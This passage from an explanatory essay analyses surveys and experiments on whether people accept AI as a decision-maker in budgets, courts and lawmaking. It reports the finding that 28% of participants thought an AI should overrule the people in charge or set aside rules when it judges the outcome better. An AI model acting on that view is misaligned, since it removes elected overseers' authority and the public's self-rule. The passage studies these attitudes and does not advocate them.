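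When politicians kept the final decision, people accepted the budget as readily as if no AI had been involved, and thought the process just as fair. They did so even though they believed the AI's suggestions reduced citizens' influence. Similarly, in the court experiments, even a brief review by a judge made an algorithm's recommendation acceptable. If elected politicians usually passed whatever the AI suggested, the public might hardly notice that it had lost its authority.

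This experiment took place before most people had used a chatbot, so attitudes may have changed. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, later compared how legitimate citizens find energy policy decisions made by humans alone and by humans with AI's support. That study covers AI only as an adviser, but the Global Dialogues provide evidence on whether people now accept AI as the sole decision-maker.

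### When the AI decides more accurately

In the ninth round, 1,103 participants in 69 countries considered what AI should be allowed to do even if it decides more accurately than humans, a premise that the polls on human control lacked. Of these participants, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

Opposition here is much higher than in the experiments on surgery and drones, where only about a third of participants or fewer still chose the human once the machine was clearly better. The comparison is loose because those participants chose between two deciders for one case, while here people judged a general rule about what AI may ever do. Still, this is the best sign so far that better performance persuades fewer people when a machine would govern than when it would treat a patient.

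At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decisions because humans are affected by them and the AI is not. This reason is close to the idea of collective self-rule, since it would also exclude a foreign administrator who never has to live under his own laws. But it could also reflect a concern about performance, because a ruler who does not suffer from bad rules may take less care to avoid them.

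The premise is also vague, because a forecast or a diagnosis can be accurate, but it is unclear what an accurate law would be. Participants may have imagined an AI that correctly predicts the effects of a tax but chooses the wrong goal. They may also have disbelieved the premise, as some people do even when researchers give them precise error rates.

The organisation's figures do not show how many people think AI could make better decisions but would still refuse to be governed by it. In its results, 36.6% of people thought AI could make better decisions than their elected representatives, and 65.8% would never let AI decide the rules. If both figures describe the same participants, between 2.4% (36.6 + 65.8 − 100) and 36.6% of them hold both views. If the overlap is 2.4%, almost everyone who refused does not think AI could decide better. If it is 36.6%, everyone who expects better decisions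 from AI would refuse to be governed by it. Researchers with access to the individual answers could easily calculate the actual overlap.

By contrast, 28% of participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues in 2025 thought that an AI should set aside existing rules, or overrule the people in charge, when it works out that this would lead to better results, according to the organisation's review of that year. This is a large minority for a proposal that would let a machine overrule a parliament. However, the participants were not typical of their countries. The organisation recruited those in the ninth round online, 67% of them were under 35, and it warns against treating them as a representative sample.

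### A better ruler from outside

Nobody in these surveys and experiments had to choose between governing themselves and being governed better by a well-meaning human outsider, so we can't tell whether the 65.8% were defending self-rule or objecting only to machines. Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them, which suggests that many would also refuse the outsider, but that question did not describe the human as an outsider or as someone who would decide better.

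Yudkowsky's claim that humanity would not hand its destiny to any external god, even a humane one, is therefore still a conjecture about what people want, as is the opposing claim that people would stop caring about self-rule if a benevolent superintelligence were available. Most people chose the better machine for surgery, but that result can't settle the question. Doctors and parents agree that the child should recover, while citizens disagree about what a good government would do.

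For the same reason, telling people that an AI would govern better is not enough. Engel and his colleagues gave four AI models three moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In two of them, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice anyone, while the other three models were usually willing. People who read about a better AI ruler will probably imagine one that shares their own values. Two voters with opposing values might therefore both say yes, although no single AI could govern as both of them imagined.
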